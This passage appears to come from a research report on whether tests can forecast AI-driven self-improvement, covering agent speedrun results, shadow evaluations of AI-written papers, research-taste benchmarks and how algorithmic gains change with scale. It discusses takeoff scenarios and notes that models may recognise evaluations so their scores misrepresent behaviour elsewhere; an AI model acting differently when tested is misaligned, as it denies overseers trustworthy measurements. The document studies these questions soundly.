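| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent, although it had reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's work and had far more time. About half of Fable 5's improvement came after the first day. At that point the two best models were 35 steps apart, and two runs of the same model typically differ by 54, so a one-day test could not have shown which was better.

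The models mostly found the same ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models dropped an idea after one noisy run, or blamed it for a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retested failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried combining pairs of changes that were each harmful alone, and one late retest saved 31 steps. But no run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest, in which familiar ideas still bring large gains. It also cites a test by the company Intology in which agents with 2.7 days and no internet reproduced less than a tenth of the progress humans had made in five months.

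### What these scores add to a growth model

In the growth models, the strength of the software loop depends on how much a better model speeds up the search for better algorithms. The August speedrun offers evidence on this because many models did the same job with the same chips. In the first day, GPT-5.5 cut 56 steps and Fable 5 cut 280, so Fable 5 worked about five times as fast.

To turn that ratio into an elasticity, we also need to know how much more went into making Fable 5 than GPT-5.5, counting both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The strength of the loop through ability would be about 0.7 if the total was ten times as much, and about 1.5 if it was three times as much. Outsiders do not know the real figure. The ratio of five is also uncertain, since GPT-5.5's gain was about as large as the usual difference between two runs of one model.

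Little can be learned about the other terms from the same scores. To measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, experimenters would have to start agents at the frontier, where no easy gains are left. The August agents started well behind it and mostly rediscovered known methods. Each run also had its own eight chips, so the runs didn't compete for compute as researchers at a company do. And a score on one kind of task can't show how much of the remaining work AI can do. METR considers it plausible that agents could solve many "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that AI companies use.

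### Open questions from unpublished papers

Much of AI research has no score to improve. Researchers have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing and what evidence would settle the question, and notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. That paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference.

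The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is a weaker test, because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted. Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

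The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that developers can measure and control by changing its weights. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers for that data.

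Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. The model had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting chips, and full web access. It could hand work to copies of itself and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix.

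Both papers failed anyway. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper got a 1. The graders found a few minor results interesting and thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, since these resembled the graders' own early ideas. But the experiments were badly chosen, and the conclusions did not follow from them. The alarm paper tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

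Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five ways in which the agents failed:

- They misjudged what publishable research requires. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated the weak negative results as real findings.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents answered by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
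- They did not abandon failing projects. The alarm agent ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never tried a new one, though it had more than four days left.
- They managed time and money badly. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

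To check whether the harness had caused the poor results, the researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent did better in that it found a real data set to work with, but its experiments were too small to settle anything and it contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began to test one solution on a larger scale. After some pilot runs, the researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original harness. It made a mistake much like the ones it was supposed to fix, making sweeping changes based on a single example.

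Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30 percent chance that each paper would get at least a weak accept. If that was right, both papers would still be rejected about half the time. The two rejections are weaker evidence than the fact that neither paper came close and the same mistakes appeared with a second model.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them toward grand negative claims. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they list this as a possible bias. The team told the agents about the evaluation, partly because it is getting harder to hide one from capable models. When models recognize a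 test, their scores may not reflect how they behave elsewhere.

The results also date quickly. Models stronger than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since come out, and the researchers plan to test some of them on more papers. They could not use Fable 5 for the main runs because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. This is a problem for any outside test, since a company may use a more capable version for its own research than the one it sells.

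A believer in fast takeoff could accept all of this and reply that AI companies can make progress without writing conference papers. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, agents that do well on the speedrun may already have the skills that matter. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

### Judging which ideas are worth trying

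The agents in the shadow evaluations started with reasonable ideas and then chose badly among them. Researchers often call the missing skill "taste", and several groups have tried to measure it directly.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differ by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident.

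The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. Almost all the other models did about as well as guessing, including Opus 5, which came second in the speedrun.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will typically score about 5 points above or below 50 percent. Fable 5's 60 percent is twice that far above chance, but it was the best of many models, so luck may explain part of its score. The human figure of 77 percent comes from cases chosen because people were sure of their answers after a discussion, which the models did not have. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time.

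*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers from 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025. They picked up the topics and general methods of each field but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the real papers on their chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably not brilliant ideas that people had missed.

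The weakness may not be specific to research. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on decisions in long projects. The models averaged about 51 percent on each of the two kinds of research decision, and 58 and 36 percent on the two kinds of engineering decision.

TASTE and IdeaTaste use human opinion or behavior as the right answer. Nobody carried out the competing proposals to see which worked. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, so these tests could miss superhuman taste. The speedrun avoids this problem because a good choice shows up as fewer steps, but its organizers have already chosen the question.

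### Long projects and many agents

Even a six-day test is short compared with a typical research project. Some of the challenges of long projects may be easier for AI than they look, though. A METR researcher argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence in early 2026 that long tasks are often many shorter ones joined together. A month of programming is much easier to divide among several people than an hour of debugging, which they can't usefully share because each step depends on the one before.

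If this holds in general, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to handle projects of any size, with some acting as managers who split up the work. The researcher doubted that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The possibility still matters for takeoff, because a test with tasks of up to 20 hours might show steady progress right up to the point where project length stops being an obstacle.

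Checking this would require testing many agents together, and the tests described here have mostly used one agent with some helpers. Even in that smaller setup, an agent in one of Prime Intellect's August runs found that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected that one of its helpers had edited the shared files. It then told its helpers to analyze without touching anything. A company with thousands of agents would have to prevent such accidents on a much larger scale.

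Tests of single tasks also miss what happens when AI takes over the last step that people still do. If agents at a company did all the engineering, while people chose the questions and decided when to give up on an approach, those decisions would be the bottleneck in the growth models. If the next model could make them well, research could speed up dramatically, while scores on PostTrainBench or the speedrun might rise no faster than before.

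The shadow evaluations suggest one way this could happen quickly. The AI reviewers rejected both papers, as the experts did. If such reviewers can reliably recognize good research, developers could use them as graders to train new models to have better judgment. But both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell whether the reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

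A test can give warning only while scores can still rise. METR measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours an expert would need. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, so few tasks were left to show the limit of its ability. Planned Obsolescence reports that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12. Task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the interval covers about two years of progress at that rate, and a model could have been far ahead of the trend without the test showing it.

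A test that no model can pass has the same problem. Suppose one model could write an acceptable paper once in a thousand attempts, and its successor once in a hundred. Despite this tenfold improvement, if each model wrote only two papers, all four would almost certainly be rejected. Experimenters would need about 69 papers from the successor for an even chance of at least one acceptance. The reviewers' scores help a little, because a rise from 1 to 3 out of 6 would be visible before the first acceptance.

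## Whether methods found on small models work on large ones

The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun sped up the training of a model with 124 million weights. Leading companies train models thousands of times larger, so these gains matter for a takeoff only if the same methods, or others found in the same way, also help with models of that size.

If the most important methods show little benefit on small models, testers could watch an AI system discover a breakthrough and score it as a minor improvement. Whether methods found on small models work on large ones also affects whether an AI system limited to small experiments could drive a takeoff. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows while the stock of chips stays the same, so each researcher has less compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025)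 lists the need for compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to such an explosion.

Suppose a full-sized training run occupies all of a company's chips for three months. In the same time, those chips could do a thousand experiments at a thousandth of the size, each taking about two hours. If small runs are a reliable guide, the company can try a thousand ideas per quarter. If only full-sized runs are informative, it can try one. (Whether extra thinking can make up for missing chips is a separate matter.)

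Researchers measure a method's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. A method that reaches the old result with a third of the compute has a gain of 3. If the gain changes with the size of the training run, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, and the gain measured in a single small test will be wrong for large models.

### How a large gain can look modest in a small test

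Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from data on hundreds of language models, that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind this figure. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (its average prediction error). It needed 1.44 times as much compute with an older way of encoding word positions, and 1.87 times as much with a normalization step moved back to its older place. None of the replacements they tested doubled the compute needed.

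The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the main kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads a text word by word and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer compares each word directly with the earlier ones, a step called attention. The new design and all the newer components together gave a 7.9-fold gain. From other papers, the researchers estimated that inventions they had not tested, such as better training data, contributed less than another factor of ten. So at small scale they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, out of a total of 22,000-fold.

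The components also helped less together than separately. Multiplying their individual gains gives 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would probably run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't fit the old engine. Testing an agent's discoveries one at a time and multiplying the results could overestimate their combined gain in the same way.

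To find the missing gains, they trained both designs at a range of sizes. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and they put this part at 1.9. The rest fell steadily with compute in both cases:

remaining loss = constant × compute^(−exponent)

The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so tripling the compute cuts the remaining loss by about 10 percent for the transformer and 7 percent for the LSTM. Because loss falls so slowly, this small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Reducing the remaining loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times as much compute for the transformer and almost 100 times as much for the LSTM. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grew from 7.9-fold at a remaining loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5.

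A tester who compared the two designs only at the easier level would correctly report an eightfold gain but would not see that it grows with compute. On these curves, the advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The curves cross near 10¹³ operations, which one graphics chip can do in about a second, and in a smaller test the transformer would do worse than the other design.

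The second large gain came from correcting a mistake that small experiments had helped cause. Developers have to divide their compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. Two years later DeepMind researchers, with a model called Chinchilla, showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching to the Chinchilla rule gives almost no gain with a budget of 10¹⁹ operations (a factor of about 1.01), but gives a factor of about 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

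The researchers then extended all their curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. On these extended curves, the change from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain and the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain, or about 1,300-fold together. All the changes that help equally at every scale multiply this by only 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a log scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total.

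### How far to trust the extrapolation

The models in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than their biggest training run. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 percent in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Even the central figure leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The LSTM's exponent may also be too low, and better settings might shrink the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

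Estimates for 2017 compute budgets, an intermediate size, provide a partial check on the curves. The curves predict a transformer advantage of about 77-fold at that size, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated 60-fold and results in the original transformer paper imply 20- to 50-fold. So the advantage probably did grow with scale, but the curves may overstate how fast.

The experiments also took little compute. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips of a type released in 2017. Training small models at several sizes and comparing the curves was therefore enough to show that the transformer's advantage was growing. But Gundlach and colleagues knew which two designs to compare. A research agent with hundreds of candidate ideas would have to test each one at several sizes, or first discard most of them after a single small run.

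### Whether large gains need large experiments

A method that worsens a small model's performance can still improve a large one's. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for this pattern with two small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They tested three methods they expected to help at any size, and two changes to attention they expected to help mainly at large scale.

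| Method | Gain at about 50 million weights | Gain at about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three methods expected to help at any size, combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares data between parts of the attention step) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A gain below 1 means the method needs more compute than the standard one. Sparse attention needed about twice as much on the smaller model and about the same amount on the larger one, so a search on the smaller model would have rejected it. The figures for the larger model are doubtful, however, because both attention methods reached a lower loss there than the standard method, which should have produced a gain above 1. The combined gain of the methods that were supposed to be independent of scale also fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size.

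Henry Josephson, a co-author, discusses the consequences for takeoff in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025). He reports the combined gain as about 3.5 and the model's size as 165 million weights, though the revised paper gives 50 million. He compares this gain with gains of 10 to 50 or more from inventions that need scale, above all the transformer, and guesses that such inventions account for about 99 percent of all algorithmic progress so far. If AI systems can find the big gains only through large experiments, a software intelligence explosion is harder to achieve than it seems.

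Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also pointed out that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though fewer and fewer training runs are near the largest size. If discoveries required runs of that size, we would expect a slowdown.

Josephson called this a fair point but replied that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips is small compared with training GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than almost anyone had a few years ago. He thinks such "mid-scale" experiments, guided by theory and good taste, are probably large enough to show which scale-dependent methods are promising.

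With this concession, Josephson and Davidson now agree that researchers can find important methods well below full scale, and disagree mainly about how far below. The transformer's history supports Davidson's view. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the original version already showed a gain of at least 20 in a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a four-thousandth of the 2023 budget above. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but researchers could notice it without a huge run.

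Josephson's answer is a bigger problem for outside testers than for a company hoping to automate its research. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips can run hundreds of mid-scale experiments at once, so its AI researchers could keep finding scale-dependent methods, but a tester with eight chips can't run even one such experiment. If the important gains appear only in experiments using at least a few hundred chips, a takeoff could depend on discoveries that no small sandbox would reveal.

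### Gains that shrink as models grow

The opposite error is to find a large gain on a small model and expect it to hold on a large one. Optimizers are a well-studied example. Most developers train language models with an optimizer called AdamW, and many papers have reported replacements that train up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

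Wen and colleagues found that much of the speedup claimed for new optimizers came from comparing them with a poorly tuned baseline. Every optimizer has settings, or hyperparameters, that people choose before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training twice as fast. A new optimizer that trains twice as fast as the untuned recipe may therefore be no better than a well-tuned AdamW. Once every optimizer was carefully tuned, none was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

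The remaining advantage shrank with model size. The best optimizers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, they no longer improved the model's average score on practical benchmarks. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. The NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon and its variants are popular, uses a model of about the size at which these optimizers had their largest advantage.

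Factors other than model size also mattered. The advantage grew when the models trained on more text per weight, and with enough text other optimizers overtook Muon. The ranking could also change during a single run, so the optimizer that led when a test stopped early might not lead at the end of a full run. A small test may reduce the model size, the amount of text and the length of the run together, and each change can shift the result in a different direction.

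*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes that the advantage shrinks. It reports that Muon and two similar optimizers stay about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. The other study covered almost the same range of sizes, so size alone cannot explain the disagreement. The paper attributes the disagreement to how the best settings change as a model grows. If researchers choose those settings badly for the larger models, a method can appear to lose an advantage it would keep with better settings.

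Wen and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem. They found the best settings at smaller sizes, used them to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion weights, and checked the prediction with a full search. The prediction was very good, but they checked it only for AdamW. Muon's settings may have been further off, which would make its advantage look too small. Neither study went beyond 1.4 billion weights. But the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained it with a variant of Muon, so at least one company found the method worth using at full scale.

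Some gains on small models may reverse on large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper on data filtering, the practice of removing low-quality text before training. Filtering helps when compute is scarce, but according to that paper, it helps less as compute grows, and with enough compute it is best to filter nothing. If an agent discovered a better filter in a sandbox, the filter would improve small models but might harm large ones.

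### How to learn more from small runs

Researchers can guard against both errors with a scaling series. They train the old and new methods at several sizes, fit a curve to each, and compare the curves instead of single results. If each run uses ten times the compute of the one before, the three runs below the largest add only about 11 percent to the largest run's compute.

For this to work, every run needs good settings, and a full search for them takes too much compute on large models. With hyperparameter transfer, researchers tune a small model and use a rule to convert its settings for a larger one. The best-known rule, µP, adjusts the learning rate and the starting weights to the network's width, so that a learning rate that works well in a narrow network also works in a wide one. The optimizer paper combines µP with a second rule that weakens weight decay (a gentle pull of the weights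 toward zero) in wider networks.

Wen and colleagues instead fitted a separate curve for each setting that changes with scale, using the best values from 12 combinations of model size and amount of text. For AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they could find. This is close to what the Chicago Pile-1 physicists had, a quantity that changes with size in a known way. But the curves cover the settings of one optimizer, and the largest model was only about twice the size of the next largest.

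A series of tests at increasing sizes is most reliable for predicting results at only slightly larger sizes. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, a 25 percent error in the gap between the exponents changes the estimated gain by roughly a third for each tenfold increase in compute. Over the six powers of ten from their reference point to the 2023 budget, it changes the estimate by a factor of 7 to 10. A company can therefore predict results at the next size up fairly well, and check the prediction before going larger. An outside group that stops at a few million weights may learn whether a gain is growing, but not how large it will become. Extrapolating from a series also assumes that the curve has no sudden bend.

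### Discoveries made by AI agents

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI agents' discoveries carry over to larger models. In the Anthropic safety project mentioned at the start, the agents' discoveries did not carry over cleanly. The speedrun and the post-training benchmarks score agents only on small models, so an agent gets the same credit for a method whether it works only at 124 million weights or also works on larger models.

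If an agent does thousands of runs at one model size and keeps whatever scores best, it will collect settings and methods that suit that size but may not work on larger models. It can also make the mistake that Wen and colleagues found in human research, comparing a new idea it has tuned for days with an old one it has barely tuned. Experimenters could check for both problems by taking each agent's final recipe, tuning the original recipe equally well, and training both at ten times the size. For the speedrun, this would mean a model of about 1.2 billion weights, which academic groups can already train.

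There is more evidence on harnesses, because testing one on a stronger model requires no new training. Srikanth and colleagues found that the harness AIDE² had developed with a cheap model also helped stronger ones, though less clearly on machine-learning contests. But they varied only the strength of the model using the harness. They did not test whether a training method works on a bigger model, which matters more for a takeoff.

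Small-scale discoveries may also run out. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents working on NanoGPT found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labor cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so stronger agents or a different setup might get further.

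### What past progress says about a fixed stock of chips

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use past growth in algorithmic efficiency to predict what AI researchers could achieve without more chips. Scale dependence makes this prediction difficult because some of that growth needed more chips.

Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a larger transformer every year with exactly the same algorithm. Its design is a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. They assume that this doubles the efficiency of an ordinary transformer at every size. The company's algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM of the same compute, but does not grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. All the apparent progress comes from using the same algorithm at a larger scale.

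Most estimates leave this out for lack of data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, which they modeled as

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here b is the quality of the algorithms and k is how much a model gains from extra compute. Ho and colleagues held k fixed and measured how fast b rose. They estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold per year, with estimates from 1 to 50 depending on which models they used to estimate k. This assumes that progress is equally fast at 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. They note that better algorithms could also change k, but they had too little data to test this. Their three estimates of k, from successive generations of Meta's Llama models, were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. If newer algorithms favored large scale,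 we would expect k to rise. The researchers can't explain the low last value and are suspicious of it.

Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that from 2017 to 2025 efficiency doubled about every 7 months when measured along the actual growth in compute, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers. On these figures, growth models that take r from the faster rate would overstate what AI researchers could do on a fixed stock of chips.

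Forethought also gives a reason to expect the opposite, which is that each new level of compute may make a new set of methods worth using. Mixture of experts may be one such method. Gundlach and colleagues assumed it gives a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two papers that estimate sevenfold and twentyfold gains at large scale, both rising with compute. A software explosion that began with far more compute than anyone has today could start with many unexplored methods, and past progress would be weak evidence of how many there were. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence could either raise or lower the chance of an explosion.

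### An AI that improves itself on fixed compute

In an appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues examine what scale dependence would do to an AI system that improves itself without getting more chips. Growth models usually assume that ability C is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, so better algorithms always help:

C = A × T

As an extreme alternative, the appendix considers algorithms that help only when there is enough compute to use them:

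C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 leaves ability at 10,000 because compute is now the limit, and further improvements to the algorithms would not raise it either.

In a test with fixed compute, this system would stop improving, but that result could be misleading. If A had reached 1,000 in the meantime and the company then doubled its compute to 200, ability would rise to 40,000. Doubling the compute would quadruple ability because the company could now use algorithms that had needed more compute to work. The supply of these unused algorithms would be limited, because the system would have to invent them before it could test them at the scale where they work.

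Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation that leaves more room for a software explosion. Past algorithms may work best at large scale because companies kept buying more chips and looked for methods that would use them well. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that people invent what suits the resources they expect to have. Researchers with little compute have had less influence on the field, but academic groups do find ways to get more out of small runs. An AI system that had to improve itself on fixed compute would have a strong reason to do the same. Rapid self-improvement might then still be possible, through a kind of progress that has been rare so far.

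If so, the system might get better only at training runs small enough for its chips. That could be enough for a takeoff at a company with a very large number of chips, since even its small runs would produce the most capable models in the world. In a sandbox with eight chips, the same process would produce a system that is good only at training on eight chips. Experimenters could test how specialized the expertise is by letting agents improve a training method for many rounds with a fixed amount of compute, then measuring the gain from each round's method again with ten and a hundred times as much.

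## Whether small tests foretell sudden jumps in ability

The benefit of a training method can grow with scale, but often along a curve that researchers can measure. Some abilities seemed to appear without such a curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. If the abilities needed for AI research arrive this way, scores from tests on small models could stay flat until just before a discontinuous takeoff.

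### Abilities that small models lacked

One example of a sudden jump comes from an arithmetic test with problems such as three-digit addition. Small versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero even as training compute increased by several powers of ten. The version with 13 billion weights did much better. LaMDA, a Google model, made the same jump at 68 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

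People could also misjudge why a model's scores stay flat as it grows. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later did well on the test with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

Some techniques also work only in large models. Asking a model to reason in steps before it answers helped only once models reached around 100 billion weights. Similarly, STOP's self-improvement loop worked with GPT-4 but usually not with weaker models. But these thresholds can change. In one study that Wei and colleagues cite, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks. Another group soon made this training work in smaller models of a different type.

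### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. One requires an answer that exactly matches the correct one, and the other requires the model to rate the correct option as the most likely.

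Suppose a task has 30 steps and every step must be right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the accuracy per step raised to the 30th power. An accuracy of 90 percent per step gives a 4 percent chance, 98 percent gives 55 percent, and 99 percent gives 74 percent. The next table assumes that the error rate halves with every tenfold increase in training compute.

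| Training compute | Errors per 100 steps | Success on the 30-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 69% |

The models improve at a steady rate, but testers who gave each one 100 tasks would probably see no successes from the first two, a handful from the third, and a steep rise after that.

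Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by how far each was from the correct one, instead of as right or wrong, the jump became a smooth slope. When they added more test questions, even right-or-wrong scoring showed that the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, just by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

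Wei and colleagues had already found part of this. On six of the tasks, the probability that the models assigned to the correct answers rose with model size even while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that this did not let anyone predict the size at which the scores would start to rise.

### When the real task is all-or-nothing

A jump that comes from an all-or-nothing scoring rule still matters if the real task has the same rule. A proof with one false step fails, and one unnoticed bug can make a whole experiment worthless. If a research project needs 30 sound decisions in a row, an agent with a 90 percent chance of getting each one right finishes about one project in 24 without help. At 98 percent, it finishes more than half. That is about 13 times as many finished projects, although a test of single decisions would show a gain of only eight percentage points.

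Errors do less damage in real projects than this formula implies. An agent that catches and fixes half of its errors raises its per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95, which raises its success rate from 4 percent to 21 percent. Errors also tend to cluster, because an agent that misunderstands the question will get many later steps wrong. If the errors are concentrated in a few projects, more of the other projects succeed than the formula predicts, and the success rate rises more gradually as accuracy improves.

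People can also correct an agent's mistakes. In the example, the average number of corrections per project falls from 3 to 0.6 to 0.3 as accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.98 to 0.99, so a company that supervises its agents would benefit gradually. But the amount of work the agents can finish unattended would change suddenly, and a loop without people depends on that amount.

Whether a sudden rise in finished projects counts as a discontinuity depends on which trend the testers had been following. They could have predicted the rise from the accuracy per step and the number of steps, but not from finished projects alone. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both be partly right in their dispute, because the underlying skill would grow smoothly while its effect jumped. But nobody has a list of the steps that AI research requires, and some of them, such as choosing a good question, are hard to score separately.

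### Jumps that remain under other scoring rules

Changing the scoring rule does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, using two measures that give partial credit. On both exams, performance still began to improve only after the model's loss fell below a certain level.

Partial-credit scores can also leave out information that a forecaster needs. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and one wrong answer 0.35, so it fails the question. If the next model shifts 0.04 from that wrong answer to the right one, it passes. To predict this, a forecaster has to know how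 the probabilities of the right answer and each wrong answer will change.

Some tasks can be solved only by models above a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without enough layers, whatever scoring rule is used. The paper offers this requirement as a possible explanation for emergent abilities in general, but the task is artificial, and researchers have not shown that the abilities needed for AI research have such a minimum.

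### How far ahead researchers have predicted

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute. It recorded the coding forecasts before training ended, and most of them were accurate.

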